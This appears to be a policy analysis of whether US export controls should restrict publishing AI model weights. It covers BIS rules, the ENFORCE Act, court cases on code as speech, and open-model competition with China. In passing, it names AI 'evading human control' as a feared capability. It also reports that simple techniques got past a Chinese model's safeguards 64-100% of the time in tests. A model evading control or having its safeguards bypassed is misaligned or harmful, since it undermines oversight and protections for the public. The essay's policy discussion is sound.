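**Training threshold.** BIS could start with the text of ECCN 4E091 and delete the note that exempts published weights. A developer knows roughly how many operations it will use before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether it needs a licence. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reports that Biden administration officials were drawn to computing power early on. Computing power becomes a worse proxy for capability as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it, and it works badly for specialised models, which can be small.

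A capability test directly addresses the dangerous abilities that people fear, and it can take account of how easily someone could remove a model's safeguards. But somebody has to find the dangerous ability before release, and a developer could publish in good faith and discover afterwards that its model was covered. The test would normally apply to weights and perhaps to code, but not to papers, which have no capabilities of their own. A broadly written law could still restrict the help that researchers give each other.

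BIS could control only a list of particular kinds of model, such as those that design pathogens, which would interfere with far fewer developers. But *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI disclosed in the summer of 2025 that their general models often exceeded human experts in biology. A list of specialised biology models would miss those. The same article warns that existing export rules against bioweapons may be increasing the risk, so more rules of this kind would not necessarily help. If BIS defined the list by technology instead of weights, the controls could also cover methods in scientific papers.

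The government could require review of a model before its weights are published. Reviewers could test for several dangers at once and clear most releases. The EAR already has a voluntary version in a note to § 734.8(b), under which research that goes through US government review counts as intended for publication once the researchers release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. A compulsory version would need a deadline, or a slow review would amount to a ban. It would also need to be explicitly limited to weights, since the existing note covers research results of every kind.

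The most defensible combination looks like a capability test that applies only to weights and a training threshold that determines which developers must take it. This would exempt papers and most small developers. It would still miss the small pathogen model in the table, so BIS would have to add a short biology list or accept that gap.

### Bills that would restrict publication

The most detailed attempt so far is the ENFORCE Act, a bill that Representative Michael McCaul introduced in May 2024 with three colleagues from both parties. The *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (U.S. Congress, 2024) defines an AI system to include its weights. It covers systems that have, "or could foreseeably be modified to exhibit", capabilities that seriously threaten national security, even if the developer supplies them with safeguards. Its examples of such capabilities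 are helping with weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and evading human control. The Commerce Department would have had a year to write its own definition.

McCaul said the bill would allow controls on closed systems without "affecting open-source models", according to a House Foreign Affairs Committee statement. The bill's text contains no such limit. The bill would let the President require licences for covered systems, "including items that are not subject to control under this subchapter", and does not mention published software. The ACLU (2024) and three other civil liberties and technology groups concluded that Commerce could use the bill to "effectively ban online publication" of AI systems, because anything online is available abroad. They asked Congress to tell BIS that open models count as published, including those whose licences restrict some uses.

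The groups read the bill more accurately. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* is right that the bill imposed no controls by itself, but the bill would have let Commerce decide whether to impose them, and a sponsor's assurance would not have bound a later administration. The bill would also have changed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions. That law protects "informational materials" from the President's emergency powers, except for materials controlled under an export statute that has since been repealed. The bill would have replaced the reference to the repealed statute with one to the current statute, so model weights under a new export control could have lost any protection they had. The committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 3, according to WTTL's *AI Export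 Controls Act Clears House Committee*, but it never became law.

According to Just Security, Senator Josh Hawley's January 2025 bill, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, would have banned exporting any AI model to China or importing one from it, including open-source models. A developer cannot post weights publicly and still keep them from people in China, so the export ban would have made open release very risky for any American developer, regardless of the model's capabilities.

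Several proposals from 2026 would give the government power over dangerous models outside export law. A House bill unveiled in July, after a hacking incident involving OpenAI, would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). For open-weight models, these powers matter mainly before release, because a shutdown order would not affect copies on other people's machines.

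The Trump administration has chosen voluntary review. Its June 2026 executive order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before deployment, according to Mills (2026) in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. MacCarthy reports that the resulting programme apparently leaves out open-weight models. That is hard to confirm because the administration has not published the framework. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers.

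### Limits on using Chinese models

Many of the measures politicians propose on open weights concern Chinese models that Americans download, and would leave § 734.7 unchanged. An import ban, a procurement rule or a sanction on a Chinese developer restricts American users but does not stop an American company from publishing its own weights.

Lawfare reported that by the autumn of 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had described sanctions as "on the table", and that there was talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its Entity List, which sets special licence requirements for foreign organisations,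 for allegedly copying American models. Zhou describes procurement bans and support for American competitors instead. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) reports on a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The House committees' November report takes a similar position. The committees regard Zhipu's open model as a serious danger, but their first recommendation is to build an American alternative at a competitive price. They also recommend tracking which models American organisations run, sharing information about threats and punishing Chinese developers who extract capabilities from American models. Requiring a licence for American open weights would make the first recommendation harder to carry out.

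## The case for leaving published work free

Defenders of the exclusion think the House committees' difficulty is general, because the United States can't easily lead in open research while requiring researchers to get permission to publish. They argue that licensing would slow American science and violate the First Amendment. They also argue that it wouldn't keep strong models from anyone, since Chinese companies publish theirs.

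### What licensing would cost research

Since National Security Decision Directive 189, US policy has been to leave fundamental research unrestricted wherever possible. In AI, much of that research depends on foreigners. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites a count by the research group MacroPolo, which found that over two-thirds of leading AI researchers in America had trained in other countries. The paper also says that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born.

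The figures cited against the June order to Anthropic also show why § 734.8 matters. If BIS narrowed that section, a university group would have to check each member's citizenship before sharing unreleased weights, and might need deemed-export licences for some members. Bloomfield and colleagues, who looked at biological information, say a first licence can take a month or more.

Universities also rely on models they cannot afford to train. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* predicts that most universities, governments and startups will build on open models. Anyone who wants to retrain a model or study its internal workings needs the weights, so API access is not enough.

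The burden would depend on how BIS drafted the rule. BIS waived the deemed-export requirement for most companies' employees under ECCN 4E091, and could do the same for students. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations would also exclude almost every university. However, Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that eight open models released between May 2025 and January 2026, from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI, each took between 4×10²⁴ and 5.8×10²⁴ operations. That is about a twentieth of the threshold, so the rule would have missed all eight, though newer models may be larger.

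Commercial weights are also not much like a journal article. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Other scientists can use such a model but cannot reproduce it. The research argument is therefore strongest for papers, code and unreleased work that colleagues share. Controls on the weights of a large commercial model would mainly hurt academics who want to download it.

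### What the courts decided about source code

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to share an encryption algorithm called Snuffle, but the State Department refused permission for both the source code and the paper describing it. Bernstein sued, and the district court held that both were speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that stops people speaking until an official approves (Rozenshtein 2024, *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*).

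A Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for Bernstein on appeal, in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), but on narrower grounds. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel rejected the government's argument that code loses its protection because a computer can run it, but expressly declined to rule on object code.

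The panel's opinion no longer has legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it and agreed to rehear the case before more judges. The government let Bernstein publish before those judges ruled. Other courts still cite the panel's reasoning.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more authority. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same kind of export rule. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court did not strike down the rule, but sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider under newly relaxed regulations. The holding still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and courts elsewhere may follow it but don't have to.

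The government can sometimes restrict code even when it is speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that the source code of a program for decoding DVDs was speech, but it upheld an order against distributing the code because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues against a general right to distribute model weights, starting from the fact that no human can read them as a programmer reads source code. A typical model is a list of billions of numbers, and even an expert has to run it or analyse it by computer to learn what it does. People share weights mainly so that machines can run them, which makes them more like object code than source code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that no human writes the weights, since a training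 process produces them.

Rozenshtein argues that weights do not count as speech just because they convey information about the model. He uses the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock, which does not become speech even though handing it to someone may be the best way to explain how it works.

Barthold (2026) takes the opposing view in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set guardrails, and that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source. In its *Public Interest Comment*, the Abundance Institute (2024) told the government that the First Amendment limits its power to restrict the publication of open models. Paradis (2024) also thinks that regulating language models raises urgent First Amendment questions. By contrast, Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) argue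 in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a model's answers are not speech, because the model intends nothing by them.

Rozenshtein accepts that people may have a right to use AI models, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. But most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. This argument is stronger for ordinary users than for a researcher who wants to modify a model, or a hospital that has to run one on its own machines. Rozenshtein also accepts that publishing weights as a protest against AI regulation would be expressive, though the government could still restrict it for an important reason unrelated to the message.

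On these precedents, papers and source code have solid protection and weights probably have less. Even if a court did treat weights as speech, it might uphold a control, as the Second Circuit did in *Corley*. A training threshold does not depend on a model's output, but a capability test does if it checks whether the model will output instructions for making a pathogen. A challenger could therefore argue that the test restricts speech based on its content, and courts review such restrictions most strictly. The capability test makes better policy but may be harder to defend in court.

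*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should have First Amendment protections anyway. This seems prudent, since without them a court could strike down the whole system years later. The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case on film censorship. Under *Freedman*, the censor must decide quickly and go to court to justify a refusal, and the court must rule promptly. Export licensing would need large changes to meet that standard, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the general statute on judicial review.

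### If the strongest open models are Chinese

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. Each open model's lag is counted from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

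Other tests show wider gaps. Epoch AI puts open models' average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in hacking skills, where Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The laboratories' unreleased models may be further ahead than these comparisons show.

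The best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one. If BIS required licenses for American open weights, it would be restricting models weaker than one anybody can download from China. Just Security argues that such limits would probably not slow China and would redirect the world's users to Chinese models. Many users have already switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026.

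Graylin and Rosenwasser also point out that Zhipu released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the June order to Anthropic, advertising access without borders. They call this the market's reply. But Zhipu must have trained the model well before the order, so the order can explain at most the release's timing and sales pitch.

The argument also assumes that Chinese companies will keep publishing. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) notes that Beijing is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of China's most advanced models. If Beijing imposed them, American limits would keep more from foreign users than they do now. Sharma adds that countries that adopt Chinese models come to depend on the next release, not on the weights they already hold, and recommends that the United States offer open models worth adopting.

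BIS could avoid most of the substitution problem by requiring licenses only for American models that are clearly stronger than the best foreign open model. Note 2 to ECCN 4E091 makes a similar comparison.

### The industry letter

There are commercial interests on both sides of this debate. The July 2026 letter against broad restrictions had 25 initial signatories, listed in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By August 3, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories warned against "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas", and argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. But they conceded that developers lose control of weights on release and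 that modified versions are hard to trace.

*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) points out that Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models. But *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Anthropic asked instead for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. The companies therefore disagree less about whether to ban open models than about how to treat the most capable ones.

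### Whether a few months matter

Supporters of controls reply that a lead of a few months can be valuable, and they have one good example. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Within five months, GLM-5.3, the Zhipu model that alarmed the House committees, offered similar abilities to everyone. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

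The number counts flaws found rather than flaws fixed, so it overstates how much safer the software became. Still, defenders clearly gained from going first. The implications for export controls are less clear, because Anthropic created the delay by keeping its own weights private, and no licence was involved. A licence requirement would have made no difference unless an American company at the frontier had wanted to publish its weights.

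The delay was also useful because defenders had the model in the meantime. A refused licence would keep weights private without giving anyone a head start. The example therefore supports a short delay before releasing an unusually dangerous model, with early access for defenders, more than an open-ended licence requirement.

### How existing controls slow biosecurity tests

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the experts they need are foreign. The EAR control unpublished information about how to produce pathogens such as the Nipah virus and toxins such as ricin. If an American tester shows a British colleague in California a model's unpublished instructions for making one of these agents, that can be a deemed export to the United Kingdom. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that companies try to finish these tests within weeks, so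 waiting a month or more for a licence tempts them to test less or to use only Americans.

The State Department's arms export rules are a greater obstacle than the EAR because they require authorisation for nearly every foreigner. Under the EAR, some biological technology can go without a licence to nationals of the Australia Group, 43 mostly Western countries that coordinate controls on chemical and biological weapons, and BIS can approve repeated transfers for several years at once. The EAR also ban Americans from assisting bioweapons work. Read literally, that ban might cover a tester who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen, though Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not.

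They want two changes:

- **Guidance.** BIS and the State Department would explain which licences testers should use, guarantee response times, and confirm that genuine tests do not break the ban on assisting weapons work.
- **Safe harbours.** Approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without a separate licence each time. The agencies could limit this to people from low-risk countries and require screening, records and audits.

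Neither change would affect the exclusion. Published information is already free of export controls, and the problem is information that companies can't safely publish. Bloomfield and colleagues see some benefit in export controls, because a company that might be liable for its model's answers has a reason to test them. Their article is good evidence that licensing slows safety work, though not that publishing a dangerous model is safe. Any new control on weights would need an exception for foreign testers.

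### Leaving publication free and controlling other things

A middle position is to keep publication free and place controls elsewhere, which fits Khawam's argument for acting at chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious chokepoint because a company needs many of them to train a strong model and cannot copy them like a file.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access, which also rescinded the AI diffusion rule, is a control of this kind. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from avoiding chip restrictions by renting computers in third countries. As Morrison Foerster describes the new § 744.24, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres that work together count as one. Data centres that already served such customers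 have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip power, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At a typical 40% efficiency, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. They could train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which took 5.8×10²⁴ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, in seven or eight months. The rule therefore makes it hard to rent enough computing power for the largest training runs but still lets renters train smaller models.

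Kimi K3, the model Moonshot released in July, shows why the government chose this target. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model and using restricted Nvidia servers through Thailand. The new rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Thailand and four other countries. The article points out that the alleged wrongdoing was fraudulent access and chip smuggling, neither of which involved publishing weights.

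Truth on the Market proposes dropping export controls that fail and relying more on the firms that provide access to models, since they are often best placed to notice abuse. Congress has also used limits on the government's own purchasing. Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works this way, and that a true ban on downloads might be unlawful.

Critics doubt that chip controls achieve much. Graylin and Rosenwasser observe that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed over three years of controls, though nobody knows how small it would be without them. The controls also act slowly. They can delay the next model, but they can't stop people from using one they have already downloaded and have the machines to run.
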